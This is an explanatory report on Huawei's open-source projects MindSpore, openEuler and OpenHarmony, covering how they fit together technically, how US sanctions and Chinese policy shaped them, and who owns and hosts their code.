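# Huawei's open-source strategy: MindSpore, openEuler and OpenHarmony

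## What are MindSpore, openEuler and OpenHarmony, and how do they fit together?

MindSpore, openEuler and OpenHarmony are three open-source software projects that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, started in 2019 and 2020. MindSpore is an AI framework, openEuler is an operating system for servers and other infrastructure, and OpenHarmony is an operating system for phones, televisions and other devices. Huawei presents them as parts of one range that runs from data centres to consumer devices. Some of the connections between them exist in working code, but others exist mainly in Huawei's presentations, and developers can replace several of the parts with software from elsewhere.

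Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a running program. Software is open source when its owner publishes its source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An operating system, such as Windows, Android or Linux, manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs share it. An AI framework is software for defining, training and running neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI. PyTorch is the most widely used AI framework.

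### Origins and licences

openEuler grew out of EulerOS, a server system that Huawei maintained for its own use. According to Linux Magazine's *Versatile Linux with eyes on the enterprise*, Huawei's developers wanted one system that would serve in the server room, the cloud and embedded equipment, and that would adapt easily to new kinds of chip. EulerOS derived from CentOS, a free version of Linux, and ADMIN Magazine's *Huawei Releases CentOS-Based openEuler as Open Source* linked the open release to the US ban on Huawei. The company announced openEuler on 18 September 2019 and published the code on 31 December, on the Chinese code-hosting platform Gitee, as reported in CnTechPost's *Huawei releases long term support version of openEuler 20.03* (2020).

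openEuler originally derived from EulerOS, but Huawei Cloud now describes EulerOS as an internal Huawei system developed from openEuler. It offers customers a third system, Huawei Cloud EulerOS, which also derives from openEuler. openEuler is free and comes without commercial maintenance.

openEuler's *Terms of Use* place the collection as a whole under the Mulan PSL v2, a Chinese licence that allows almost any use, but each component keeps its original licence. The Linux kernel at the centre of the system carries the stricter GNU General Public License, so a company that distributes a modified kernel has to publish its modifications.

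Huawei open-sourced MindSpore on 28 March 2020, also on Gitee, under the Apache License 2.0, another permissive licence. In its announcement, MindSpore (2020) traced the project to a plan Huawei had presented in 2018 for a full set of AI products: chips, the software that drives them, a framework (MindSpore), and tools for building applications. Huang (2020), a Huawei engineer, wrote in *Enabling the Open Source AI Native Ecosystem with an AI Specific Computing* that the framework makes full use of Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, and makes it easier to get started in AI development.

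OpenHarmony 1.0 was released on 10 September 2020. Its release page (OpenHarmony, 2020) lists prebuilt files for three small chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company. The project also mostly uses the Apache licence. The OpenChain Project (2024) describes OpenHarmony's aim as an open framework for the operating systems of all kinds of smart devices.

HarmonyOS is a separate, commercial operating system that Huawei builds on OpenHarmony and keeps partly closed. OpenHarmony began when Huawei gave the base framework of HarmonyOS to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in 2020 and 2021, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Makes HarmonyOS Open Source to Boost It as Android Alternative* (2021). The Eclipse Foundation, a European counterpart that works with OpenAtom, classes HarmonyOS as a commercial distribution of OpenHarmony. OpenHarmony's permissive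 licence lets any company add closed parts to the open base and sell the result, but the base does not include Huawei's own additions.

openEuler later went to OpenAtom too, whereas MindSpore was not on the foundation's project list in December 2025. Huawei has opened other basic software besides, including the openGauss database, which openGauss (2020) released under the Mulan licence. When Huawei (2020) presented its "basic software" that October, it named openEuler, openGauss, MindSpore and a data-query engine called openLooKeng. OpenHarmony, then a month old, was not in the group.

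### The layers

In an Ascend server, an ordinary processor, called the host, runs the operating system and the developer's Python program, while the Ascend chip does the heavy arithmetic. CANN, Huawei's software layer for Ascend, sits between the framework and the chip. Triton-Ascend's *安装指南*, the Chinese installation guide to a tool for programming Ascend chips, places MindSpore, PyTorch and TensorFlow (Google's framework) above CANN and the AI processors below it.

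From bottom to top, then, the order is Ascend chip, CANN, framework. openEuler runs on the host and supports CANN and MindSpore as it would any other installed program. A device has a similar arrangement with smaller parts:

| Layer | Server, for training | Device, for use |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A model in Python | An app |
| Framework | MindSpore | MindSpore Lite |
| Connection to the AI chip | CANN | Neural Network Runtime (NNRt) |
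| Operating system | openEuler | OpenHarmony |
| Hardware | Host processor and Ascend chip | Ordinary processor, with or without an AI chip |

### From Python to the Ascend chip

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations on blocks of numbers called tensors. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs, until its outputs are close to the right answers. To do this, the framework needs the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly.

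A network with a single weight *w*, an input *x* and a target *t* might have the error *L* = (*wx* − *t*)². Calculating this error takes three basic operations: *a* = *wx*, *b* = *a* − *t* and *L* = *b*². Each has a known derivative, and multiplying these derivatives by the chain rule gives d*L*/d*w* = 2*b* · 1 · *x*. With *w* = 3, *x* = 2 and *t* = 5, the error is 1 and the gradient is 4. The gradient is positive, so a slightly smaller *w* will reduce the error. Frameworks perform the same calculation for every weight in a model. This is called automatic differentiation, and MindSpore's *Functional Differential Programming* explains it in these terms.

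MindSpore first turns the Python code into a computation graph, a map of the operations and the data that passes between them. It parses the program into a syntax tree, which represents the code as nested parts, and then translates the tree into MindIR, its own graph format. In a simple example from MindSpore's *Graph Construction*, a function that adds *x* and *y* and returns the sum becomes a graph with two inputs, one addition and one return.

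Only the functions that a developer marks go through this process. The rest of the program can run line by line, as Python normally does. A marked function is slow on its first call because MindSpore is compiling it. Later calls are faster if MindSpore can reuse the compiled version. Large functions benefit most, and marking many small ones may slow a program down.

The marked code must also use a restricted form of Python. MindSpore offers two ways around the restriction. One reads Python's bytecode, the intermediate instructions that Python produces, and leaves ordinary Python to run whatever it cannot convert. The other, still experimental, runs the function once and records the operations. The recording contains no branches, so if a later input should take a different path through the code, the result may be wrong.

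MindSpore then differentiates the graph by source transformation, which means the compiler rewrites the program into one that also computes gradients. Each function in the rewritten program returns its normal result and an extra function, the backpropagator, which converts the derivative of the error with respect to the function's output into the derivative with respect to its inputs. In the example above, the backpropagator for the squaring step multiplies by 2*b*, and the one for the first multiplication multiplies by *x*. The compiler builds a backpropagator for the whole calculation that calls the individual ones in reverse order.

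PyTorch computes the same number by operator overloading, according to MindSpore's README. Each basic operation has its own derivative rule. PyTorch records the operations as they run, then works backwards through the record, applying the chain rule. The record holds only the branches the program took, and a loop that ran ten times appears as ten copies of its contents. This method is easier to build, but the gradient calculation doesn't exist until the program runs, so a compiler can't improve it beforehand. Source transformation preserves branches and loops in the gradient program, which the compiler can simplify before any data arrives.

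MindSpore's developers claim better performance on this basis, but their README gives no measurements with the comparison. The comparison describes PyTorch's ordinary line-by-line mode, but PyTorch has also had its own compiler, torch.compile, since 2023, so the difference is smaller than it was.

The last stage fits the graph to the hardware. The compiler first makes improvements that help on any chip, such as calculating constants in advance and removing duplicate work. It then regroups operations, because the ones that make sense to a programmer are often the wrong size for a processor. A very small operation leaves the chip waiting for data, and one that doesn't divide well across the cores leaves some of them idle.

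On Ascend, MindSpore can run a whole graph without returning to the host after each operation, because the chip has AI Cores for large tensor calculations, an AI CPU for single numbers, and a CPU that controls the flow of work. MindSpore's design overview calls this "sinking" the graph to the device. A developer can sink several training steps at once, so that results return to the host only every few steps. For models too large for one chip, MindSpore divides individual operations across a cluster and searches for the division that requires the least computing and communication.

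### One model, from server to device

Suppose a developer is training a model on an Ascend server running openEuler, for a phone app that tells cats from dogs. A container, which packages a complete software environment, is a convenient place to start. MindStudio's *CANN Container Setup*, a guide to Huawei's development tools for Ascend, gives the sample image name `8.5.1-910b-openeuler24.03-py3.11`, which identifies most of the layers: CANN 8.5.1, an Ascend 910B chip, openEuler 24.03 and Python 3.11. The developer adds MindSpore's Ascend build, defines the network in Python and trains it on labelled photographs.

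The developer then exports the trained network as a MindIR file. By default, MindSpore compiles a broad range of Python syntax, but its *Introduction to Graph Mode Programming* says that MindIR export requires the strict syntax setting, because some of the constructions allowed by default have no equivalent in the file format.

The exported file, which ends in `.mindir`, suits servers. Phones and other small devices need a different format, `.ms`, as MindSpore's overview of inference explains (inference is the use of a trained model, as opposed to its training). A program called `converter_lite` makes the change. Following OpenHarmony's *Using MindSpore Lite for Model Conversion*, the developer gives it the input format, the input file and a name for the output:

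`./converter_lite --fmk=MINDIR --modelFile=pets.mindir --outputFile=pets`

The result is `pets.ms`. An optional setting stores the weights as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which roughly halves their size. The guide supplies the converter for Linux on x86-64 processors, the type Intel and AMD make, so a developer whose Ascend server has Arm processors would do this step on another machine. According to MindSpore's *Device-side Models Conversion*, the copy of MindSpore Lite on the device must be at least as new as the converter.

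MindSpore Lite is a system component of standard OpenHarmony, so the phone needs no separate installation. According to OpenHarmony's *About This Kit*, the app has to choose the hardware and the number of processor threads, load the `.ms` file, supply the photograph as input, run the model and read the output. The developer can write these steps in ArkTS, OpenHarmony's main language for apps, or in C or C++.

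If the phone has an AI chip, the app can reach it through NNRt, which connects frameworks to chips from different makers. These chips are fast but support a limited set of operations. According to OpenHarmony's *Using MindSpore Lite for Model Inference (C/C++)*, MindSpore Lite sends the operations it can to the AI chip and the rest to the ordinary processor.

### Which parts depend on one another

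CANN is the hardest piece to remove from this chain. MindSpore needs it to use an Ascend chip, and its developers regularly adapt the code to new CANN versions; the change log for December 2025 lists several such changes. Switching to PyTorch does not remove the need for CANN. The *Installation Guide* for MindIE SD, a Huawei image-generation tool, tells users to install CANN first, and then PyTorch with an add-on called Torch NPU.

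MindSpore can run without Ascend. It has builds for ordinary processors on Linux, Windows and macOS, and one for Nvidia's graphics chips. The Nvidia build is a weaker alternative, because in January 2026 the README still listed only CUDA 11.6, a version of Nvidia's software from early 2022. Other chip makers can connect their hardware through MindIR.

openEuler is easier still to replace. Huawei Ascend's *Installing CANN* gives commands for fifteen operating systems, among them Ubuntu, Debian and CentOS. MindStudio recommends openEuler for its containers but accepts Ubuntu. Nothing in the cats-and-dogs example would change in substance if the server ran Ubuntu.

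MindSpore Lite, which runs models on the device, is part of OpenHarmony, but it also runs on Android and iOS, according to MindSpore's device documentation. Its converter accepts models from TensorFlow and Caffe and models in the ONNX exchange format. It also accepts PyTorch models if the developer builds the converter from source with that option switched on. An OpenHarmony phone can therefore run a model that was developed without MindSpore's training software, an Ascend chip or openEuler.

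openEuler and OpenHarmony share some code. openEuler includes hmdfs, a file system that lets connected devices work with the same files, and openEuler's *Frequently Asked Questions* says hmdfs came from OpenHarmony. The example doesn't use hmdfs, and the server and the phone exchange only a model file.

Huawei has promised closer integration than this. Min (2022), in *Huawei*, a post on a fan site, reported that MindSpore's chief architect, Jin Xuefeng, planned to make the framework a built-in AI engine for both HarmonyOS and Euler that year, connecting device, edge and cloud. Huawei did this on devices, where MindSpore Lite now ships as the built-in engine of HarmonyOS. On servers, MindSpore and openEuler are compatible and recommended for use together, and the talk of a single base for everything is mostly branding.

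## Why did Huawei build these projects in the open, and what did US sanctions change?

Huawei announced MindSpore in October 2018, seven months before the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, so the sanctions did not start the project. But Huawei published the code of all three projects after the restrictions began, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, later gave US pressure as a reason to do more open-source work. Huawei would have had commercial reasons to publish the code even without sanctions, because other firms adopt shared software more readily and some users of that software buy Huawei's chips.

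### The order of events

Huawei presented Ascend, CANN and MindSpore together at its Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai on 10 October 2018. In the announcement, Huawei (2018) included an "open global ecosystem" in its strategy but did not mention publishing MindSpore's source code.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence.

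| Project | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| MindSpore | Huawei announces it (October 2018) | Huawei publishes the code (March 2020) |
| openEuler | Huawei already uses its parent, EulerOS | Huawei announces it (September 2019) and publishes the code (December 2019) |
| OpenHarmony | Huawei is developing its own device system | First release (September 2020) |

The decision therefore can't have caused MindSpore, though fear of something like it may have played a part. The Trump administration began its campaign against Huawei in 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *Huawei CEO calls for push into software to weather US pressure* (2021). In TMTPost's *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair* (2025), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company chose not to support CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, because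 CUDA might one day become unavailable. He said many experts opposed MindSpore, but Huawei pushed ahead anyway. Xu was speaking after six years of sanctions, so this is weak evidence of what Huawei was thinking in 2018.

Because EulerOS came first, sanctions can explain at most the timing of openEuler's release.

Of the three projects, OpenHarmony is the most closely linked to US sanctions. OSW's *Open code, closed system* (2025), from a Polish research centre, treats HarmonyOS as a direct result of them. In *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation*, a study for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati and Meinhardt (2021) write more cautiously that Huawei "doubled down" on the system after losing its Android licence. Their account fits the dates better, because Huawei unveiled HarmonyOS in August 2019, less than three months after the Entity List decision, and could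 hardly have developed an operating system from scratch in that time. The first OpenHarmony release also targeted small devices, so it was not an immediate replacement for Android on phones.

### What the restrictions reached

US sanctions hurt Huawei's phone business by restricting its access to Google's services. Android's base is open source, but most Android apps depend on Google Mobile Services, a proprietary bundle. The blacklisting stopped Google from providing those services, or technical support, for new Huawei models, as Kirton (2021) reported in *Huawei founder urges software push to counter U.S. sanctions*. Huawei could still use Android's published code, and early phone versions of HarmonyOS included it.

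Chips were a harder loss because Huawei designed its Ascend processors but relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. Under the regulations of BIS, the department's export-control bureau, some foreign-made goods fall under US jurisdiction because they were made with US technology or in a plant built with it. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese company could therefore need an American licence. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025), also for MERICS, concludes that the Entity List and this rule together barred Huawei from TSMC.

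According to Xu in TMTPost, Huawei had so few Ascend 910 chips that it didn't dare sell them to internet companies and reserved them for key national industries and public services. In 2022 Huawei moved to the 910B, which it designed for SMIC, China's most advanced processor maker, to manufacture. Internet companies employ many of China's AI developers, so the shortage probably kept MindSpore from reaching some of the people Huawei most needed to win over.

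### The rule on published software

Published code is largely outside these controls. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules for most US commercial exports, exempts unclassified software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting software on a public website counts as making it available. Nobody needs a licence under these regulations to send such software to Huawei.

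The version in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, current to August 2026, contains three limits:

- The software must be unclassified.
- Encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code meets conditions set out in another section. This matters for operating systems, which normally include encryption.
- Files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver, stay under the regulations even when someone posts them online.

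The exemption also covers only the code, not private technical help, paid products or chips. Arcesati and Meinhardt note that in June 2020 students at Chinese universities on a US blacklist lost access to MATLAB, a proprietary program for mathematical work. The US government can change the rule and has amended it three times since June 2016. Chang and colleagues therefore say only that export controls cannot target open-source frameworks "at present", though they think restrictions on PyTorch and TensorFlow are unlikely.

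The exemption mattered to Huawei mostly for code written outside the company, since the United States could not withhold software that Huawei's own engineers had written. openEuler consists largely of Linux and other international projects, which the exemption keeps available to Huawei. The exemption also lets an American developer publicly post an improvement to one of Huawei's projects, whereas sending the same work privately to a Huawei engineer might require a licence.

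### Why publish the code?

Ren Zhengfei made the continuity argument in a memo to staff that reached the press in May 2021. He argued that advanced hardware would be hard to produce in the short term, so Huawei should build up software, including HarmonyOS and MindSpore. Software, in the words Kirton quotes, was "outside of U.S. control". An AFP report in The Jakarta Post adds that Ren wanted Huawei to go open source "on an even greater scale". He also expected this to give Huawei some leverage, because if American and Chinese standards diverged, US companies would lose access to Huawei's markets as Huawei had lost access to theirs. AFP got the memo from Huawei, so the company evidently wanted outsiders to read it. Ren was still making a similar case four years later, when *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design* (Lim, 2025) reported that he saw open source as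 a way around the controls.

This is a good reason for Huawei to own its software, but it does little to explain why Huawei publishes it. A closed system would protect Huawei just as well if a supplier withdrew, and Huawei does keep parts of HarmonyOS closed. With foreign open-source projects such as PyTorch and Linux, the danger is losing updates or access to the website where developers work, since anyone with a copy of the code can go on using it. China Policy (2026), a newsletter on Chinese government policy, cites a 2021 warning from Wang Xiaodong, then an official at China's National Information Centre, that sanctions could cut off updates overnight.

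A better reason to publish the code is to get others to adopt it. A company that builds on a competitor's closed product has to trust the competitor not to raise the price or withdraw it. If the code is open, the company can keep its own version. China Policy reports that Chinese businesses and government buyers worry about being tied to one supplier when a single company controls a project. Huawei needs such buyers if its software is to become a common base. On its website, Huawei lists other benefits of open source, including faster development, lower costs and the work of talented programmers it doesn't employ.

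An open licence only partly addresses the buyers' worry. They can copy the code, but they have no say over which changes Huawei's engineers accept, and a company that develops its own version has to maintain it. The right to copy the code also helps Huawei's rivals. OSW lists easier competition and the leakage of technology out of China among the risks of the open model.

Huawei also expects to earn money from the machines that run the software. "Our monetization strategy for AI is focused on hardware," Xu (2025) said in a September keynote, which the company published as *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He then committed to opening more of Huawei's AI software, including most of CANN. Free software makes an Ascend chip more useful without adding to its price, and a developer who writes for CANN needs an Ascend chip to run the code. Huawei had stated the commercial aim more generally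 in an earlier source. In *Focus on Basic Open Source Software and Promote Open Source Development* (2022), the biography of Ren Xudong, Huawei's chief open-source liaison officer, describes using open source to build an industry around Huawei's products and support the company's commercial success.

The hardware argument fits MindSpore better than the other two projects. openEuler runs on other companies' servers, and other manufacturers can sell OpenHarmony devices without buying anything from Huawei. Xu's statement also came five years after MindSpore's release, so it can't show that Huawei had the same plan in 2020. In 2021 Ren turned to software because Huawei couldn't get enough advanced chips, but by 2025 the company had chips to sell again and was giving software away to help sell them.

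Giving the software away works only if customers find it usable with Huawei's chips. Chang and colleagues report frequent random crashes on the chips and say that changes to CANN can force developers to rework a model for the next Ascend generation. According to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly encountered unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in CANN when it turned to Ascend. Xu conceded to TMTPost that Huawei's tools lagged behind Nvidia's, but blamed habit for engineers' reluctance to switch. The reported crashes suggest that engineers also have technical reasons for their reluctance.

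The last argument is that the people who lead a framework decide which chips it supports first and which features get attention. According to China Policy's summary of the 2021 article, Wang pointed out that Google designs its AI chips and TensorFlow around each other, which gives its own engineers an advantage that outside users can't match. Huawei can do the same with Ascend and MindSpore. However, leading a framework brings little influence if few others adopt it, and a company can also gain influence by working on projects it doesn't lead. Huawei says it was the largest contributor to version 6.10 of the Linux kernel, and cites an index that ranked it ninth among companies contributing on GitHub in 2024, up from 27th in 2019.

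### Chinese state policy

Beijing's interest in open source is older than the sanctions. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a state-funded attempt to replace Microsoft Windows. Arcesati and Meinhardt write that in 2014 MIIT, the industry ministry, promoted the open-source cloud system OpenStack among state-owned companies. OSW traces the first plans to use open source for software development to an official programme of 2016. According to MERICS (2021), the government wants to keep access to foreign technology and build a domestic supply.

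China's 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, encouraged open-source algorithms as part of AI innovation. In its software plan for the same period, MIIT said it wanted two or three open-source communities with international influence and more than ten high-quality projects by 2025. It asked leading companies to start projects in fields including AI and operating systems, and promised to develop Chinese foundations and code-hosting platforms. It named a possible break in the supply chain as one of the industry's main problems, but also called for more cooperation with foreign open-source organisations.

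Huawei's projects match this description closely, but MIIT's 2021 plan can't have prompted their release, because all three were already public. The plan gave Huawei official backing for work already under way and gave the ministry existing projects to count towards its targets. Chang and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in AI frameworks, where the government sets the goal of self-reliance and leaves development to large technology companies.

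China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*, a short summary of Reuters coverage, says the draft explicitly supported open-source AI communities. That September, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an action plan for AI and software. The ministry aims to develop at least five high-quality open-source projects by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). The business news outlet Yicai reports that it also wants several open-source communities with international influence by 2030. The ministry had set much the same goal for 2025.

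### A split commons?

Open-source projects benefit from many contributors because each contributor's fixes help the others. If Chinese developers withdraw into their own projects, they and developers elsewhere may duplicate each other's work. Arcesati and Meinhardt argue that an ecosystem cut off from international communities could slow innovation and drive away China's best programmers. Similarly, Chang and colleagues consider self-reliance in AI neither feasible nor desirable because research depends so heavily on international collaboration.

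Chinese regulators can now penalise the hosts of open-source communities that fail to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models and datasets promptly, according to China Policy. These duties burden small firms and individual developers most. OSW sees a more basic conflict between the Communist Party's wish for control and open-source development, which depends on public criticism.

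Defenders of Chinese-led projects reply that open source was never neutral, because American companies and American law strongly influence it. GitHub restricted developers in Iran because of US sanctions, which alarmed China's technology industry. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Linux kernel project removed Russian developers, which OSW cites as an example of politics entering open source. People can therefore lose their place in a project even while its code remains public. Neither has happened to Huawei's engineers, who were still contributing heavily to Linux in 2024, but the risk is real enough to justify some precautions.

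So far the split is limited, and developers in the United States and China are still working on the same software. *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* (Chen and Jiang, 2025) covers 114 prominent open-source projects connected with large language models. Among contributors whose location was known, developers in the United States made 37.4% of the contributions and those in China made 18.7%. But the figures come from GitHub accounts, so they would miss developers who had moved entirely to Chinese platforms.

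The drawbacks of a deeper split would also vary by project. openEuler shares the Linux kernel and much other code with its foreign counterparts, so each can use the other's improvements. MindSpore duplicates much of the work done on PyTorch, and a model written for one framework must be converted before it will run in the other.

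## Who owns the projects, and where is their code hosted?

The OpenAtom Foundation owns OpenHarmony and openEuler, while Huawei still lists MindSpore among its trademarks. Huawei's engineers still write most of OpenHarmony, even though the company no longer owns it. All three projects now host their code on AtomGit, a platform the foundation helped build.

An open-source licence sets out what people may do with the code, but someone still owns the copyright and the trademark, and someone controls the website and the accounts that can accept changes. MindSpore's Apache licence, for example, lets anyone sell an altered version of the framework, but they need the trademark owner's permission to call it MindSpore.

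### The foundation and the ministry

OpenAtom registered with China's Ministry of Civil Affairs in June 2020, according to its then chairman, Sun (2023), in *为开发者服务 让梦想成为现实*. TMTPost's *Huawei Donates openEuler to OpenAtom Foundation* (2021) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Inspur, Qihoo, Tencent and China Merchants Bank among the founders. Huawei still helps fund the foundation and is one of thirteen platinum donors named on its website, along with Alibaba and the American chipmaker Intel.

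MIIT supervises the foundation, according to Caixin's *Huawei Donates Operating System to Chinese Tech Nonprofit* (2021). Sun wrote that state funds helped pay for the foundation's AtomGit platform. At the platform's relaunch in October 2025, MIIT vice minister Xiong Jijun said the new AI community would strengthen China's capacity for original innovation, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025). The foundation is therefore legally separate from Huawei but close to the ministry, though none of this shows that officials take part in decisions about code.

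The OpenAtom Foundation gives projects a legal home, but it also accepts competing ones, so a place there doesn't make a project China's chosen system. By November 2021 it had received small operating systems from Alibaba and Tencent. Five days before Huawei announced the openEuler donation, the OpenAnolis community, which includes Alibaba's cloud division, said it would donate Anolis OS, a rival server system.

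### What Huawei gave away

Huawei had already handed over the code for OpenHarmony, in 2020 and 2021, when it announced the openEuler donation at an industry summit in Beijing on 9 November 2021. TMTPost gives the fuller account of what changed hands:

- copyright in the code, with a licence to related intellectual property
- more than 8,000 software packages that Huawei and the community had checked
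- four Huawei tools: iSula, A-Tune, StratoVirt and secGear
- more than 30 Chinese and English trademarks, and the project's web domains
- the systems for building and testing the software, the code hub and the platform for running the community

Huawei could donate only the parts of openEuler that it owned, so the foundation received Huawei's contributions and the supporting structures around them. Contributors to Linux and openEuler's other outside components keep their copyright. The engineers stayed with Huawei, and Deng Taihua, who ran its computing business, said the company would keep investing in openEuler's technology, marketing and training.

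Huawei also kept the name HarmonyOS and its Chinese equivalent, 鸿蒙 (Hongmeng), both of which it claims in its trademark policy. The foundation's project, OpenHarmony, is called 开源鸿蒙 ("open-source Hongmeng") in Chinese, so its name contains a word that Huawei claims. Device makers can use OpenHarmony's code freely, but they have to be careful about how they use 鸿蒙, the name Chinese customers know best.

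OpenHarmony graduated on 21 November 2025, according to *开源鸿蒙的“成年礼”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. An open-source project graduates when its foundation judges its organisation and development mature enough to leave incubation. It stays with the foundation afterwards. openEuler has also graduated.

### MindSpore's separate arrangement

MindSpore was not on OpenAtom's project list in December 2025. In May 2026 the foundation reported more than 50 graduated and incubating projects on its home page but did not name them, so it is unclear whether MindSpore has joined since.

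Huawei has published no clear reason for the difference, but a plausible one is commercial. Huawei wants rival phone and server makers to use OpenHarmony and openEuler, and a neutral owner reassures them. Many of MindSpore's users already depend on Huawei for Ascend chips, so transferring MindSpore would win over fewer sceptics, and Huawei would lose more control.

MindSpore has its own council and technical committee. Ding Cheng chairs the council and Jin Xuefeng chairs the committee, according to the Science and Technology Daily report *昇思MindSpore AI框架下载量超1300万* (崔, 2025). Jin works for Huawei as chief architect of the basic software for Ascend. The report does not identify Ding's employer.

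Most of the committee's members come from outside Huawei. A MindSpore page from October 2025 lists 20 members, 15 of them from universities and research institutes, including Peking University and the University of Edinburgh. Two are clearly Huawei managers, and a third is a MindSpore architect. A page from May 2026 lists 13 core members, so the committee may have shrunk, or MindSpore may be counting differently. The committee makes technical decisions, coordinates technical resources and is responsible for release quality.

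MindSpore's early charter contained rules meant to limit the power of any one company. It gave a technical steering committee control of the code repositories, releases, websites and brand. Each member organisation could have only one representative in the founding seats, and decisions needed a majority. The drafters adapted this model from ONNX, which had borrowed it from Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers.

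That limit did not apply to the ten special interest groups that the charter set up to do the programming, in areas such as the compiler, data processing and the software that runs graphs on Ascend. Every active contributor in a group could vote, no matter how many worked for the same employer, and these contributors also elected the approvers, who could merge code. A company that assigned enough engineers to a group could therefore win its votes while holding a single seat on the steering committee. The committee could impose a cap later if it saw a problem.

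Ownership of the MindSpore name is less clear. An early version of MindSpore's *Legal Statement* attributes the trademarks on the project's website to the "MindSpore open source project", but Huawei's policy lists MindSpore among the trademarks that Huawei owns and has registered in China or other countries. Huawei's policy is the better guide because it names a company, which can hold a trademark, whereas an open-source project is not normally a legal person. The charter let the steering committee manage the brand, which is compatible with Huawei owning it. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, also named Huawei as the developer and certificate holder in a security certificate for MindSpore 1.2.

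### How much work comes from outside Huawei?

The foundation's ownership would mean little in practice if Huawei supplied nearly all the labour. The best figures available are for OpenHarmony. IT168's *六年筑基，鸿蒙生态闯入“深水区”* (2026) reports that Xie Shaofeng, the foundation's current chairman, put developers from outside Huawei at nearly 30% of the total and 20% of core developers. The article also attributes 16.7% of the code to outside developers, but names no source for that figure.

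| Project and date | Group or work counted | Share from outside Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHarmony, 2026 | Developers | Nearly 30% |
| OpenHarmony, 2026 | Core developers | 20% |
| OpenHarmony, 2026 | Code | 16.7% |
| MindSpore, December 2022 | Certified developers and promoters | 343 of 377 (91%) |

If the OpenHarmony figures cover the same people and period, the average outside developer wrote about half as much code as the average Huawei developer. A few companies do much of the outside work. IT168 credits Shenkaihong, the largest contributor after Huawei, with more than 6.5 million lines, and Hoperun with more than 1.8 million. The whole project has more than 140 million lines, so the 16.7% written outside Huawei would be about 23 million. These two companies would account for roughly a third of that. The estimate is rough because contributed lines may later be removed from the code.

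The share of core developers is the most useful guide to control, since in most projects core developers review other people's changes. Huawei has four-fifths of them, so it could win almost any vote in which developers sided with their employers. But the shares don't show how OpenHarmony's committees vote or who sets their agenda. Hoperun's subsidiary Runkaihong was one of seven founding members of the project group, and its vice president, Yu Dawu, told IT168 that the company had helped discuss the architecture, the basic interfaces and the compatibility rules from the start. Runkaihong sells systems based on OpenHarmony and benefits from looking influential, but it does have a seat in the group.

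Huawei also has influence because it chooses what to release. In June 2026 Gong Ti, who heads software in its device business, announced that Huawei would publish the software for NearLink, a short-range wireless technology, through OpenHarmony on 15 July, and it did so that day. Outsiders can now work on the code, but they had no say in when Huawei released it.

The foundation owns OpenHarmony's name, websites and code, which protects the other companies from a sudden change of terms. If Huawei left, the foundation would keep these but lose about 70% of the developers. Zhang Xiaofeng, executive chairman of the project group's working committee, says the share of developers from outside Huawei is rising.

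openEuler is harder to judge. Caixin reported nearly 10,000 developers in November 2021, without a breakdown by employer.

MindSpore has published many contributor figures, but they don't show who owns the project. According to Min, Huawei reported nearly 1,500 core contributors and 740 external ones in March 2022, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the 1,500 include the 740. By April 2025 MindSpore was claiming more than 45,000 "core contributors", about thirty times as many. The project probably changed its definition, since 45,000 people is too many for a core team in any ordinary sense.

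The 91% in the table comes from a list of people MindSpore had certified as outstanding developers or promoters. Such schemes exist to attract outsiders, so the figure is weak evidence of who writes the framework. The share of merged code or of approvers would be much better evidence.

### From Gitee to AtomGit

Most projects manage their code with Git, which gives every developer a full copy of the code and its history, so the code is easy to move to another website. Bug reports, pull requests, permissions and user accounts are harder to move because they belong to the hosting platform. A pull request is a proposed change together with the review of whether to add it to the main code.

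MindSpore began on Gitee in March 2020, so it never had to move its main repository off GitHub. It kept a synchronised copy, or mirror, on GitHub. In July 2025 the project still described its GitHub account as a mirror, though it accepted bug reports and pull requests there too.

In May 2022, Gitee hid many public repositories and began to review them by hand before making them visible again. It told developers that it had no choice but didn't explain why, and many suspected government pressure. Prior review reverses the usual open-source practice of publishing first and correcting mistakes in public. It also makes a Chinese platform a less certain alternative for developers who fear losing access to GitHub.

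CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, and Huawei Cloud launched GitCode on 22 September 2023. According to GitCode's *About Us* page, a company in Chongqing operates the platform, which relies on Huawei's software and development tools. Huawei was thus much more closely tied to GitCode than to Gitee. That December, the foundation presented AtomGit, which it had developed with Alibaba and CSDN.

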